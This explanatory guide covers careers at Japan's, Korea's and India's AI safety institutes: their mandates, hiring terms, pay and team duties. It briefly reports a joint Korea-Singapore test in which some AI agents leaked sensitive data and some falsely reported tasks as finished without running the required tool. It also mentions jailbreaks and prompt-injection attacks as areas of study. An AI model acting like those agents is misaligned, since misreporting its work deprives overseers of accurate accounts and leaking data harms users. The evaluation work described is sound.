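# Careers at the national AI safety institutes of Japan, Korea and India

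## What are the three institutes, and what can they do?

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that studies and tests AI systems for risk. Its staff run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, where it is weak and what harm it could cause. They also work on improving these tests, because current methods are new and a poor test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) includes both testing models and developing the science of measurement in its definition of an AISI.

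The UK government founded the first AI safety institute in November 2023, the month it hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Until then, governments had learned most of what they knew about frontier models, the most capable models available, from the companies that built them, and ministers wanted their own technical staff. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leaders agreed to link such institutes in a network. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count similar bodies in 10 other countries in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, and point out that the UK institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill.

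The institutes of Japan, Korea and India rely on voluntary cooperation and cannot order a company to submit a model, change it or hold it back. Their work differs a good deal. Korea's AISI had tested 42 models by April 2026. Japan's AISI mostly produces guides, tools and standards that companies can use to test their own systems, and it plans to start evaluating frontier models itself. India's AISI has a mandate and a design, but the government was still setting it up in July 2026.

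### Japan's AISI

Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) dates from February 2024. Its annual report, *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), describes it as a "virtual organization". The Cabinet Office and twelve other ministries and agencies take part, including the National Police Agency and the ministries for defense, health and agriculture. So do five public bodies with technical expertise: the research institutes RIKEN, NII, NICT and AIST, and the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA). IPA hosts the institute and houses its secretariat.

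Japan's Cabinet Office and ministries set policy and give the institute directives. The institute then investigates safety evaluation, examines standards and considers how to put them into practice. In the UK, by contrast, a single ministry makes both the policy and the technical decisions. The Japanese institute acknowledges drawbacks in its arrangement. The participating organisations have different rules for handling information, the governance has several layers, and the institute finds it difficult to respond flexibly and promptly.

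The secretariat has six teams and had about 30 people in March 2026. The Strategy and Planning Team deals with ministries, companies and foreign counterparts. The Framework Team writes guides, and the Technology Team writes technical guides and does technical verification. The other three teams cover security, international standards and "utilization", which means finding out how businesses use AI and involving them in safety work.

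The institute defines AI safety broadly, which helps explain that last team. Its definition covers fairness, privacy, transparency and protection against attack, as well as physical, psychological and economic harm to society. Much of its output therefore concerns the ordinary use of AI in companies, which matters for applicants whose interest is catastrophic risk from frontier models.

The institute's work centres on two guides. The *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* sets out what a business should look at when it tests a system. The other guide covers red teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or misbehave. The institute revised both in March 2025, adding test items for multimodal systems (those that handle images or sound as well as text) to the first and detailed procedures from a trial on a prototype system to the second.

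Guides alone weren't enough to get companies to test their systems, because turning general advice into test questions and datasets takes specialist knowledge and much trial and error. In September 2025 the institute released an open-source evaluation tool, along with its data, to put the guides into practice. The next month, about ten companies joined a task force to report where the tool does and doesn't fit their business. The institute plans to use their comments in new versions from the 2026 financial year.

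The rest of the list is long. It includes:

- a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems (March 2025)
- a guidebook on data quality (latest version December 2025)
- a framework for responding to AI incidents (January 2026)
- handbooks for organisations that appoint a chief AI officer (March 2026)

The institute also runs, with the economy ministry, the study group that updates the AI Guidelines for Business, Japan's voluntary code for companies that develop, provide or use AI. More than 30 organisations take part in the institute's working group on practical trials, which has subgroups for robotics, healthcare, data quality and conformity assessment.

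The Standards Team, too, works on conformity assessment, which means checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard. Its members act as secretaries in Japan's national committee for SC 42, the international committee on AI standards, and chair the drafting of two Japanese standards, JIS Q 42005 and JIS Q 42006. They have also travelled to Europe to discuss ISO/IEC 42007, a planned international framework for assessing AI systems, and the standards that will accompany the EU's AI Act. This committee work is slow, but it may shape what companies do more than any single test, because certifiers need a written standard to check against.

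Japan's AI Act, in full effect since 1 September 2025, is meant to promote AI research and use. Article 16 provides for government investigations into matters such as deepfakes and copyright infringement. Japan's institute expects to give these investigations technical support, but it lists no power of its own over companies. The Cabinet's Basic Plan of December 2025, which is based on the Act, calls for a much stronger institute, with about twice the staff and a role in the technical evaluation of AI models.

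Frontier testing is also still planned. The institute says it "will start building" an environment for third-party evaluation and then evaluate the abuse of frontier AI. It signed a memorandum of cooperation with the US developer Anthropic in October 2025, which may help. But its annual report describes no tests of a frontier model before release, and the model tests it does describe are joint exercises with institutes abroad.

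### Korea's AISI

Korea's AISI opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. Its host body is the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government-funded institute under the Ministry of Science and ICT. On its page Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization*, it shows three sections and a support office:

- **AI Safety Policy and International Collaboration** studies policy, works with institutes abroad and responds to AI risks in national security.
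- **AI Safety Framework** classifies risks, builds the testing infrastructure and runs the evaluations.
- **AI Safety Research** plans and carries out more basic research.

On the opening day 24 companies and institutions from industry, academia and research also launched a consortium with the institute as its hub.

The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, told reporters at the opening that it would be "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency", according to the Asia Business Daily. He wanted to ensure that Korean AI companies met no obstacles abroad. He also hoped that the National Assembly would pass the AI Basic Act, Korea's general law on AI, which it did the following month. The Act took effect in January 2026.

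As enacted, the Act gives Korea's institute a statutory basis, which Japan's and India's lack. Article 12 allows the science minister to operate an AI safety institute and lists its tasks, including risk analysis, policy research, evaluation methods, standards and international cooperation. The Act also places duties on companies, including safety duties for developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The minister enforces these duties, and the institute supplies expertise.

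Kim maintained this position in a November 2026 interview with ZDNet Korea (김, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*), saying that the institute neither licenses releases nor stops them. It assesses the risk and provides evidence, and companies and the government then decide whether to release a model or restrict some of its functions.

Between January 2025 and April 2026 the Korean institute tested 42 Korean and foreign models, some of them open-source. For most of that time outsiders could learn very little about the results. The main exception was Kanana, a model from the Korean internet company Kakao. The list the institute published in May 2026 gave the models' names and the test items but no data, as the reporter 이 (2026) explains in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*. 이 links this secrecy to some people's doubts about what the institute was achieving, and reports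 a guess from people in the industry that it feared exposing a gap between the big foreign models and those in the government's own programme to build Korean foundation models.

In June 2026 the institute changed course and decided to gradually publish more. It began with the detailed report of a joint test with Singapore's institute on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. The test examined whether agents leak data while following normal instructions. Some did, by looking up, passing on or disclosing sensitive information through misjudgement. Agents that did the task well did not always handle data safely, and some agents reported a job as finished without having run the tool it required. The report identifies the models only as A, B, C and so on.

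Kim's new rule is to publish nearly everything unless the company concerned refuses, and to withhold some names on request. This is a real improvement on a bare list, but it lets each developer veto publication of its own results, roughly as one would expect from an institute that depends on developers' cooperation.

The same dependence explains when the institute tests. Its pre-deployment work has been on domestic systems. It took part in advance assessments of AI at Kakao and at the National Assembly, and it carried out the safety evaluation for the government's foundation-model programme. Foreign frontier models are harder to access before release. 정 visited the institute in October 2026 and described tests of the latest Korean and foreign models for risks in cybersecurity, national security and the autonomous behaviour of agents (정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전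 시험장' 가보니*). Those tests do not require pre-release access.

Agreements with the large developers might eventually provide such access. The institute signed one with OpenAI on 17 June 2026. The two sides will share evaluation methods, knowledge about benchmarks and good practice for high-risk fields, and exchange technical information so that the institute can develop tests suited to Korean language and society. *"고위험 AI 안전성 강화"…정부, 오픈AI와 협력 확대* (김, 2026) reports that the two sides left specific projects and dates for later talks, and that OpenAI already had agreements with the institutes of the US, the UK and Japan. The ministry signed separate agreements with Google DeepMind in April and with Anthropic on 18 June. The Anthropic agreement covers red teaming of autonomous agents and the risk of misuse in Korean.

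The reported terms of the OpenAI agreement do not include a right to test models before release. Five months later, Kim still named model access as the problem to solve. He told 김 that companies do not invite the institute in merely because it wants to run a test. He thinks the institute should improve its testing skills while seeking access through diplomacy and new rules.

The institute has asked the government for a test facility, cut off from outside networks, where Korean companies could try out their systems without a failure spreading. It also plans to open a portal, as early as the start of 2027, where members of the public can report harm from AI. Kim does not expect his staff to do all the testing. He would like specialist firms to take on particular fields, because judging whether a model helps someone make a dangerous chemical takes different expertise from judging whether it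 is addictive for teenagers.

### India's AISI

The Indian government announced India's AISI in January 2025. The institute is part of the "Safe and Trusted AI" pillar of the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme that began in March 2024, so it is based on a government programme rather than a statute. Its host body is the Digital India Corporation, a company that the IT ministry set up, because IndiaAI, the division that runs the programme, belongs to that corporation.

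India's institute has a "hub and spoke" design, in which a small central office gives work to partner organisations. IndiaAI published a call for partners in May 2025 and later extended the deadline from June to 9 July. Universities, research institutions, companies, start-ups, trusts and government agencies could each submit one proposal if they had expertise in AI and the necessary infrastructure. Each successful partner was to set up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell" to carry out technical work. The centre would assign this work according to the partner's expertise and could change it as needs changed.

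Much of the Indian institute's research is meant to happen in the cells at its partners, so a researcher on an institute project may well work at a university or a company and never join the central office. Job seekers may want to ask IndiaAI which partners now have a cell, and on what subject, before deciding where to apply.

The mandate has four parts. The institute is to:

- develop Indian tools, benchmarks and measurement systems that reduce AI risks
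- write frameworks and guidelines that fit Indian conditions
- train the people and organisations concerned
- prepare the country for the next generation of AI systems

India's institute says it is interested in safety problems that matter to the developing world. Its mandate does not explicitly mention frontier models or commit it to testing any model before or after release.

On a cautious reading, India's programme is real but the institute is not yet fully set up. IndiaAI wrote in its 2025 call that the institute "has been established". In July 2026, the news agency ANI (2026) wrote in *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* that it "is being established" as a hub for research and development, based on a junior IT minister's written reply to parliament. The central office was still advertising for a director that May, and a Hindustan Times opinion piece of 1 October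 urged India to get an institute, as though it had none.

India's AISI cannot compel companies either, because its mandate gives it no enforcement power, and new rules that might provide one are delayed. On 8 October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, with safety as its main concern, according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He also said that industry would have to take primary responsibility for dealing with the risks. The paper had not appeared by 6 December, and the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

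### The international network

Japan and Korea were among the ten founding members of the network that the Seoul summit had called for, but India was not. The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, a few days before Korea's AISI opened. At their fourth meeting, in San Diego in December 2025, they agreed to rename the group from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK and US institutes had also dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year. India hosted the fifth meeting in February 2026, alongside its AI Impact Summit, and the network released a document there on what its members agree and disagree about in evaluation. One point of agreement, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute, is that an evaluation should have a clear purpose.

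The network's most practical work is its joint tests, in which several institutes run the same kind of evaluation and compare methods and results. The second exercise tested models in different languages and the third tested agents, and the members released reports on both at their Vancouver meeting in July 2025. Smaller groups also do some of this work, as in the Korean test with Singapore. Japan's AISI takes part in Singapore's red teaming challenge, and in January 2026 it brought Japanese security companies along.

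A country that builds few frontier models still has reason to test them, in large part because of language. Kim told 김 that the same model can do better or worse on a safety test depending on whether the tester writes in English or Korean, so a good score abroad does not show how it will behave for Korean users. He also wants Korea to align its criteria and methods with those of other leading countries, so that they accept results from the institute in Seongnam and companies do not have to repeat the test in each market. That recognition would give developers a reason to come to the institute voluntarily.

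## How do people get hired, and on what terms?

IPA employs the people who work at Japan's AISI, ETRI employs those at Korea's AISI, and people who work at India's AISI have contracts with IndiaAI. Pay, contracts and visas at each institute therefore follow the rules of a public body that mostly does other work.

Openings are few in all three countries. Japan's AISI is growing and looks first to companies and ministries for staff on loan. ETRI advertised two student internships at Korea's AISI for the summer of 2026. IndiaAI advertised four posts between January and September 2026, all in management or project support.

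### Japan

The basic arrangement at Japan's AISI is full-time secondment, in which people work at the institute while remaining employed by their own company. Much of the institute's recruitment guide, *AISIで一緒に未来をつくりませんか* (26 December 2025), is therefore written for companies.

The company and IPA sign a secondment contract, and IPA pays the company a salary at IPA's own rate. Full-time secondees return to their company one day a month to report on their work and hear what their colleagues need. People with rare expertise can come for two or three days a week instead.

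The institute also appoints some highly specialised people as expert members (専門委員) and pays them by the hour. Members of its working groups are unpaid volunteers.

The institute also wants direct applicants but gives them much less information. The guide doesn't list salary figures, contract length or any nationality rule, so a foreign applicant would first have to ask IPA about eligibility and visas.

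Staff normally work in the Tokyo office. The institute allows remote work when someone's circumstances or duties call for it, and invites people who would need to work from far away to discuss it.

Public bodies buy much of their work through tenders, and a company that lends staff can still bid for any work that its own secondee doesn't handle. The same rule applies to the employers of people who join through a concurrent post or a side job.

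Suppose an engineer at a Japanese security company builds tools for testing chatbots and wants to do similar work at the institute. She earns 800,000 yen a month, and IPA's rate for her is 650,000 yen (both figures are illustrative). If her company agrees to second her, IPA pays the company that rate. The company can keep her on her old salary and make up the difference of 150,000 yen a month, or ask her to accept less. She can return to her old job when the secondment ends. If she applies directly, she gives up that job, IPA pays her 650,000 yen a month, and her job security depends on the length of IPA's contract.

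Seconding her could also stop her company from bidding for some of the institute's contracts. The institute has paid NEC and other firms to develop a tool that automatically checks whether a model gives harmful output, according to *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, the Cabinet Office's (内閣府) draft plan of 7 April 2026 for strengthening the institute. If the engineer worked on the next version of that tool as a secondee, her company could not bid to build it. A firm that sells testing tools might therefore refuse to lend her, or agree only if she joined a different project. Secondment is the safer choice for her if the company will cover any shortfall in her pay. Applying directly makes more sense if the company refuses, or if she plans to leave it anyway.

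The guide's fact sheet gives a total of 35 staff, 20 of them full-time. (The fact sheet is dated 26 December 2026, a misprint for 2025.) In April 2026 the Cabinet Office counted 31, including people from IPA and RIKEN who hold concurrent posts. The totals may differ only because they count part-timers differently.

Holding two jobs is common at AISI Japan, even for the director. Akiko Murakami, who holds that post, is also a managing executive officer and group chief data officer at the insurance group SOMPO Holdings, according to the institute's July 2026 overview, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について*. Ministries and the five partner bodies also supply people through committee seats, concurrent posts and secondments.

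On 19 December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told her ministers to aim for 200 people at Japan's institute, on a par with the UK's. The Cabinet Office's draft plan aims for 60 people in the 2026 financial year, which ends in March 2027, and 100 by the 2028 financial year, but sets no date for reaching 200. The government also put 8.8 billion yen into strengthening the institute through a supplementary budget.

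The Cabinet Office asked ministries to lend civil servants for about 13 of the new places, for one to two years each, starting between April and July 2026. Growing from 31 people to 60 would add 29 places, leaving about 16 for everyone else. The institute was filling these mainly with researchers and other AI specialists.

It is hard to tell how far this has progressed. In September 2026 a Korean lawmaker's office still put Japan's current staff at 31, but that number may come from the April plan.

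Pay could become an obstacle, since IPA may not be able to match private salaries. On the day Takaichi set her target, a committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party urged the government to let the institute pay specialists more than civil servants earn, and on more flexible terms. The committee also asked for stable funding and for the Cabinet Office to share responsibility for the institute. The Cabinet Office's list of matters to settle in spring 2026 includes those two issues but not pay.

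The draft plan also calls for using Japan's security clearance system to protect information, so some posts may require vetting. Foreign applicants may also want to ask about this early.

### Korea

People apply to the Korea AI Safety Institute through ETRI's recruitment site. The institute's careers page, *AISI Career*, directs readers there and lists the backgrounds the institute is looking for. It does not state pay, contract terms or any nationality rule.

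In the summer of 2026, ETRI advertised two internships in its AI Safety Research section in Pangyo, with one place each. One intern would work on making and detecting deepfakes, and the other on finding personal information in training data and model outputs. ETRI listed them together with internships in other fields, including robotics, satellites and displays.

ETRI's *2026년 하계 연구연수생 공개채용 (일반채용)* (2026) lists the conditions for the whole intake of up to 169 interns in 110 fields. About one in 85 of the places was at Korea's AISI. Applicants had to be undergraduates in their third year or above at a Korean or foreign university. Students on leave and those due to graduate in August 2026 could apply, but anyone who had a job or had one lined up could not. Each person could apply for only one field.

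ETRI took applications online from 28 April to 12 May and chose interns on their documents alone. Under what Korean public bodies call blind recruitment, applicants must leave out their age, sex, home region, family and physical condition, and ETRI can reject an application that hints at any of these. It still collects details of degrees and research experience, including the name of the university.

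The internships ran from 1 July to 31 August and paid 2.34 million won a month before tax and social insurance. ETRI offered no accommodation, because it is short of dormitory places.

Foreigners could apply, but before starting they needed a visa that allowed them to work at ETRI, and ETRI would cancel the appointment of anyone who could not get one. It planned to announce the results on 11 June, which left 20 days to arrange a visa. In practice the internships suited foreign students who were already in Korea with permission to work, or who could get it quickly.

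ETRI has more freedom over pay than it used to. In June 2024 the government allowed its research institutes to spend their technology royalties on staff, which in effect removed a cap on salaries, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute*. ETRI had earned 101.2 billion won in royalties over three years, more than enough to pay a few people very well. Its president at the time, Bang Seung-chan, welcomed the change as a way to attract a leading scholar as the first director of Korea's AI safety institute. He was talking about that one post, and ordinary researchers may have gained nothing.

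The institute's model evaluation section had only seven people, six who did technical testing and one who dealt with laws and norms. Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party member of the National Assembly's science committee, obtained these figures from the science ministry and the institute in September 2026, as 김 (2026) reported in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*.

Six is only part of the institute's staff, and neither the reported figures nor the careers page gives a total. The number isn't comparable to Japan's 31, which includes planners, standards specialists and people who write guides.

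Even so, a team of six can't offer many jobs. The institute's budget for 2026 was 8.9 billion won. Lee's office put Japan's, after the supplementary budget, at more than 80 billion won, about nine times as much. The Korean team also had only five servers with the specialised chips that run large models, two of them rented from a commercial cloud provider.

Lee blames part of the problem on the institute's position inside ETRI, which he thinks makes it harder to recruit specialists and evaluate models independently. He wants the National Assembly to amend the AI Basic Act to give the institute its own budget and hiring power. Applicants could then apply to the institute directly. For now, they need to watch ETRI's recruitment site and check whether each post is in Pangyo, where the institute is based, or at ETRI's main campus in Daejeon, some 140 kilometres to the south.

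### India

On 1 January, IndiaAI (2026) advertised for one assistant manager in project management and gave applicants until 14 January. The post was in the "Safe and Trusted AI" pillar as a whole rather than specifically at the institute.

The advert's general conditions are the fullest account of IndiaAI's terms. IndiaAI offers the job "purely on Contract/Consolidated basis". In Indian public employment, consolidated pay usually means a single fixed sum without the separate allowances that permanent officials get. The post is temporary and gives no claim to a permanent one, whether already vacant or advertised later. IndiaAI can end the contract with one month's notice, or immediately if it pays a month's salary instead.

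The job is in New Delhi, but IndiaAI can transfer the person to other project locations. Applicants who work for the central or a state government, a public-sector company or an autonomous public body should apply through their employer or provide a "No Objection Certificate" from it by the interview. IndiaAI interviews only shortlisted applicants, can raise the required qualifications to shorten the list, and may appoint nobody.

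IndiaAI gave no salary, contract length or nationality rule in the January advert. It said the maximum age applies on the closing date, but not what that age is. Someone who would have to move to Delhi for the job has good reason to get the salary and contract length in writing first, because IndiaAI can easily end the arrangement.

The next advert, IndiaAI's *Director* (2026), was for the head of the institute and closed on 2 June. This was also a single contract post in New Delhi with the possibility of transfer. The director was to finalise the institute's scope of work, which IndiaAI had not fully settled some 16 months after the government announced the institute. The director was also to recruit researchers, engineers and policy specialists, so most of the institute's technical jobs were still to come.

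Two more adverts, each for one contract post in Delhi, closed on 21 September. IndiaAI's *General Manager* (2026) was for a manager to lead the whole "Safe and Trusted AI" pillar, including its team and outside experts. One of the duties was to support the "establishment and build-out" of the institute, including its institutional design. IndiaAI's *Assistant Manager, Safe & Trusted AI Pillar* (2026) was for a coordinator to support the general manager.

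IndiaAI did not say in either September advert whether it had appointed a director. It also did not say whether the second assistant manager would replace the first or work alongside them. Applicants may want to ask about both, because a new director could still change the institute's plans and will probably choose much of its staff.

The short web notices for the director and the two September posts do not list pay. Each links to a longer notification, where applicants can look for the salary, the age limit and any rule on nationality. Applicants may need to check the Digital India Corporation's site often, because IndiaAI allowed only two weeks for applications in January.

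### Jobs at partner bodies

People can also work on these subjects without joining an institute. In Japan, some of the institute's output comes from its partner bodies. According to the Cabinet Office, the National Institute of Informatics (NII) built datasets for making the answers of Japanese language models safer, and Japan's AISI then supplied them to other countries under its own name. The April plan also calls for the institute to commission research from another partner, AIST, on the safety of robots that work alongside people. A researcher at a partner body may therefore do the institute's work while holding a more conventional research job.

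The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) is a partner that recruits in English. It advertised two relevant fixed-term researcher posts, with one opening each and a first contract to 31 March 2027. NICT can renew the contracts for up to five years in total if the researcher meets certain conditions. Both jobs are five days a week, seven and a half hours a day.

NICT's *Fixed Term Researcher* describes a post at its centre for AI security in Chiyoda, central Tokyo. The researcher would look for weaknesses in software and AI systems and study how to evaluate models. NICT asks for a doctorate or an equivalent research record, and pays 541,000 to 558,000 yen a month, or about 6.5 to 6.7 million yen a year.

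The other post, also titled *Fixed Term Researcher*, is at NICT's cybersecurity laboratory in the western suburbs of Tokyo. The researcher studies attacks on AI systems, such as hidden instructions that hijack a language model, and defenses against them. The post pays more, at 585,000 to 622,000 yen a month, though it requires only a master's degree. Researchers can largely choose their own topics within the laboratory's mission.

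These monthly figures are basic salary, and NICT adjusts them when government pay changes. Neither advert contains a nationality rule. The laboratory post requires English, and Japanese is only an advantage, which makes it more realistic for most foreign researchers than a post at the institute itself. The main drawback is the first contract, which would come up for renewal after only three months for someone who started in January 2027.

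In India the equivalent jobs would be in the cells that partner organisations set up for the institute. The partner would normally be the employer, so a university's rules on pay, contracts and foreign staff would apply. One place to enquire is the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras, an engineering university in Chennai. Its website has a careers section and a page for the institute, CeRAI's *AISI (AI Safety Institute)*. The page doesn't prove that the centre has a cell, so applicants may want to ask whether it does, who would employ them and how long the funding lasts.

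## What work do the posts involve, and what skills do they ask for?

Korea's AISI looks mainly for people who can test AI models or do research on them. Japan's AISI has technical posts too, but most of its teams write guides, work on standards or coordinate with other organisations. The Indian posts so far are for managers and coordinators.

### Japan's seven teams

The recruitment guide from AISI Japan describes seven teams, including an international one. AISI Japan's *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), the Japanese edition of its annual report, lists only six teams as of March 2026. The international team is not among them, and five of the six have international coordination among their duties. Anyone interested in the international job may want to ask first whether that team still exists.

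The Technology Team works most directly with models. It sets up the computing environment for evaluations, designs and runs benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks with a way of scoring them) and writes software for testing. It also follows new research and writes technical guides based on it. The institute expects applicants to include engineers from AI companies, AI researchers from universities or industry, and people who have worked in security or evaluation.

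The Security Team studies attacks on AI systems. It examines the model, its data, its connections to other software and its supply chain, and builds test environments to find weaknesses. The guide stresses that the aim is to understand threats and prepare for them, not to attack systems for its own sake. The work suits security engineers, analysts and researchers, as well as consultants with experience in risk analysis. Team members need to write clear reports because other teams use the findings in their guides.

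JAI-Trust, a project to build benchmarks for the safety and security of generative AI in Japan, gives an idea of the technical work. It has eight subgroups, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*. They cover:

- bias
- harm from conversations with AI
- false information
- risks specific to one field of use
- jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules
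- information leaks
- agents
- security

The institute has also begun to measure dangerous abilities itself. It tested how well models can develop attack code and judged the ability of models with downloadable weights to be "limited". GLM-5.2, one of the downloadable models, averaged 2.80 on a 16-point scale, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22. Although Japan's AISI has published many guides, these tests give applicants who want to do this kind of work a reason to consider it.

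The Utilization Team works on AI in particular industries. It runs the working group on practical trials, sets out what could go wrong in a given use, and prepares checklists and teaching materials. In October 2026 the institute named education and "geo-AI", which deals with maps and location data, as priority fields alongside healthcare and robotics. The team expects applicants who manage a company's use of AI, do applied research, or have run trials across an industry. Knowledge of a field such as healthcare is useful even if the applicant has never trained a model.

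The Framework Team collects guidelines from Japan and abroad, drafts new ones for use across industries, and explains them to companies. It also makes "crosswalks", which match the terms and requirements of one guideline to those of another, and has made one for the Japanese and US guidelines. The institute expects applicants from corporate AI governance, consulting, think tanks, industry associations or standards work.

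The Standards Team takes part in international committees and studies how certification could work for AI. One idea is to combine a check of how a company manages AI, under the ISO/IEC 42001 standard, with a check of the product itself. The work involves many meetings. The institute chairs the drafting committees for two Japanese standards, and each committee met six times during the year. Suitable backgrounds include experience on standards committees, at certification and testing bodies, or in a company's quality management.

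The Strategy and Planning Team negotiates with ministries, manages the budget, tracks the other teams' projects and handles publicity. The institute expects applications from current and former civil servants, consultants, and planners from international organisations or industry associations. The International Team, if it still exists, follows policy abroad and arranges joint tests with other institutes. Its work would suit people who have run international projects or handled external relations for a government body, a nonprofit or a global company.

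### What Japan's AISI asks of everyone

According to the guide, all staff should score about 730 or more out of 990 on TOEIC, an English test that Japanese employers often use, and at a minimum should not find reading English a burden. The standard test covers only listening and reading, so a good score doesn't show that someone can argue a point in a meeting. That matters because every team does some international work, although who joins calls and trips depends on role and abilities.

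The institute also wants basic knowledge of AI technology, safety and governance, of digital technology in general, and of risk management and security. Staff must be able to write documents such as guidelines and teaching materials.

The guide puts these common skills at about levels 3 to 6 of a "skill standard", which it doesn't name. It probably means the seven-level scale in Japan's IT Skill Standard, which IPA maintains. Roughly, the levels on that scale are:

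- **Level 3:** does the required work independently
- **Level 4:** has an established specialism and leads in solving problems
- **Level 5:** is a leading expert within a company
- **Level 6:** is a leading expert in the country

If so, the range is from competent professional to nationally known expert, and most new graduates would fall below it. The institute invites both experienced AI specialists and people who are interested in AI and want to try the field, so a mid-career auditor or security analyst who is new to AI could be a realistic candidate.

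IPA also has a more senior post for specialists. Under rules it adopted in March 2026, IPA can hire them for up to five years at a standard salary of 9 million to 20.55 million yen a year. They need advanced knowledge, experience and a record of achievement in AI, and must take on a management role.

Japan's institute doesn't state how well applicants must know Japanese. Most posts probably require enough to draft professional documents and take part in long meetings, since the staff write guidance for Japanese companies, deal with a dozen ministries and agencies, and draft national standards. The recruitment guide is also in Japanese.

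The technical and security teams may be able to make exceptions to the Japanese-language requirement for people with rare expertise. NICT doesn't require Japanese for its AI security post, but its researchers write academic papers, for which English is enough. Much of the safety institute's writing is for Japanese businesses. Before applying, a foreign applicant without good Japanese should ask IPA which documents the job would require them to write.

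### Korea

Korea AI Safety Institute has a single list of skills for the whole institute, and gives no required degree or years of experience. Two items concern policy: developing policies and guidelines that make AI safer, and research on AI ethics and guidelines around the world. Five are technical:

- safety frameworks and evaluation, with experience of development methods from fields such as safety-critical software, nuclear systems and healthcare
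- current techniques for using language models, such as having a model reason in steps or look up documents before it answers
- benchmarking and testing language models
- testing safety through prompts and dealing with attacks such as jailbreaks
- research in machine learning, including generative models and reinforcement learning

The last item on the list is English good enough for technical discussions.

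The mention of nuclear systems and healthcare is unusual. Engineers in those fields have long had to show that a system is safe before anyone relies on it, and the institute wants people who can bring their methods for doing so to AI. It explicitly welcomes people who aren't AI specialists.

The evaluators' work includes deciding which risks need attention at national level. Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* gives as examples models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons and models that could get around human oversight. The policy staff compare other countries' rules, respond to national security risks and offer a consulting service, according to the institute's *AI Safety Policy*. They also do humanities and social science research on AI ethics and literacy, which opens these jobs to people without an engineering background. The institute's *AI Safety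 Research* says the research section tries to predict future risks and develop safety technology for them.

The joint test with Singapore's institute on whether agents leak data is a good example of an evaluator's work. In an invented case, an agent has to tell a customer when a parcel will arrive, and the customer's file also contains card details. The tester checks both whether the agent sent the right date and whether it looked up or passed on anything it didn't need, because an agent could send the right date and still leak the card number.

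Testers have to score how well an agent does the task separately from how it handles data. They also have to check what the agent did, because its final message can be false. This work takes programming skills to set up the tasks and tools, and patience to go through the records.

Testing AI agents is becoming a more common part of the work. Kim, the institute's director, said that a fixed list of questions is not enough to show how an agent will act, so testers need to watch it complete whole tasks in a virtual environment. In cybersecurity, for example, testers used to give a model separate security puzzles. Now they need to test whether it can find a weakness, enter a system and reach a goal. These tests take longer and testers have to repeat them, which requires more computing power.

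Money Today's *[Exclusive] Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reported in August that Korea had no system or procedure for verifying models before release. Applicants who hope to examine unreleased frontier models may therefore not get to do so at Korea's AISI.

Staff also work with other institutes and with the public. In October 2026 the institute's researchers and engineers met their counterparts from Japan's AISI for a first joint technical workshop, attended by 30 people. 春夏冬 reports that the Korean staff presented their work on red teaming models that handle images or sound. In November the institute and the science ministry recruited 80 volunteers to report AI errors and risks. The institute checks the reports, uses them in its research and passes them on to the companies concerned.

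Most staff probably need Korean, though the careers page doesn't mention it. The institute has built its own Korean-language benchmark data, and a tester who can't read the answers would have trouble judging them. Policy staff work with Korean government committees, and ETRI advertised the 2026 internships in Korean. Someone with little Korean probably has the best chance in basic research, where the language of the test data matters less.

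### India

The director of India's AISI has the broadest job. IndiaAI wants the director to form partnerships with universities, start-ups, companies, civil society and ministries, and to recruit the institute's staff. The director also oversees evaluation and red teaming of AI systems developed or used in India, commissions research suited to the country's languages and society, and represents the institute abroad. The director needs to be able to judge technical work, but would mostly manage the people who do it.

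The general manager for the whole "Safe and Trusted AI" pillar has similar duties, plus a budget and a programme of grants and competitions for Indian researchers and start-ups. IndiaAI also puts the general manager in charge of evaluating and benchmarking models. This overlaps with the director's role, so candidates for either post should ask who would decide what to test.

The assistant managers' work is much more routine. The one IndiaAI advertised for in September schedules meetings, takes minutes, keeps records and chases partner organisations about deadlines. When the pillar runs an evaluation, this person arranges the logistics, coordinates data collection and keeps the technical teams and outside evaluators in touch with each other. The January post has somewhat more responsibility. Its holder assesses project proposals and presents them to managers, then tracks the projects' progress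 and risks.

For the January post, IndiaAI required a bachelor's degree in engineering, economics, public policy, business administration or a related field, and preferred a master's. Applicants also needed at least two years' experience in technology policy and two in project management or similar work. The advert doesn't make clear whether the same two years can count for both. Project management certificates were an advantage. The requirements didn't include programming or machine learning.

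IndiaAI's short notices for the other three posts don't list qualifications. All four adverts are in English and none sets a language requirement.

The most technical related job is at the National e-Governance Division (NeGD), another division of the Digital India Corporation. NeGD runs digital public services such as DigiLocker, where people store official documents. Its listing *AI Safety Researcher* describes one contract post in Delhi that closed on 23 August 2026.

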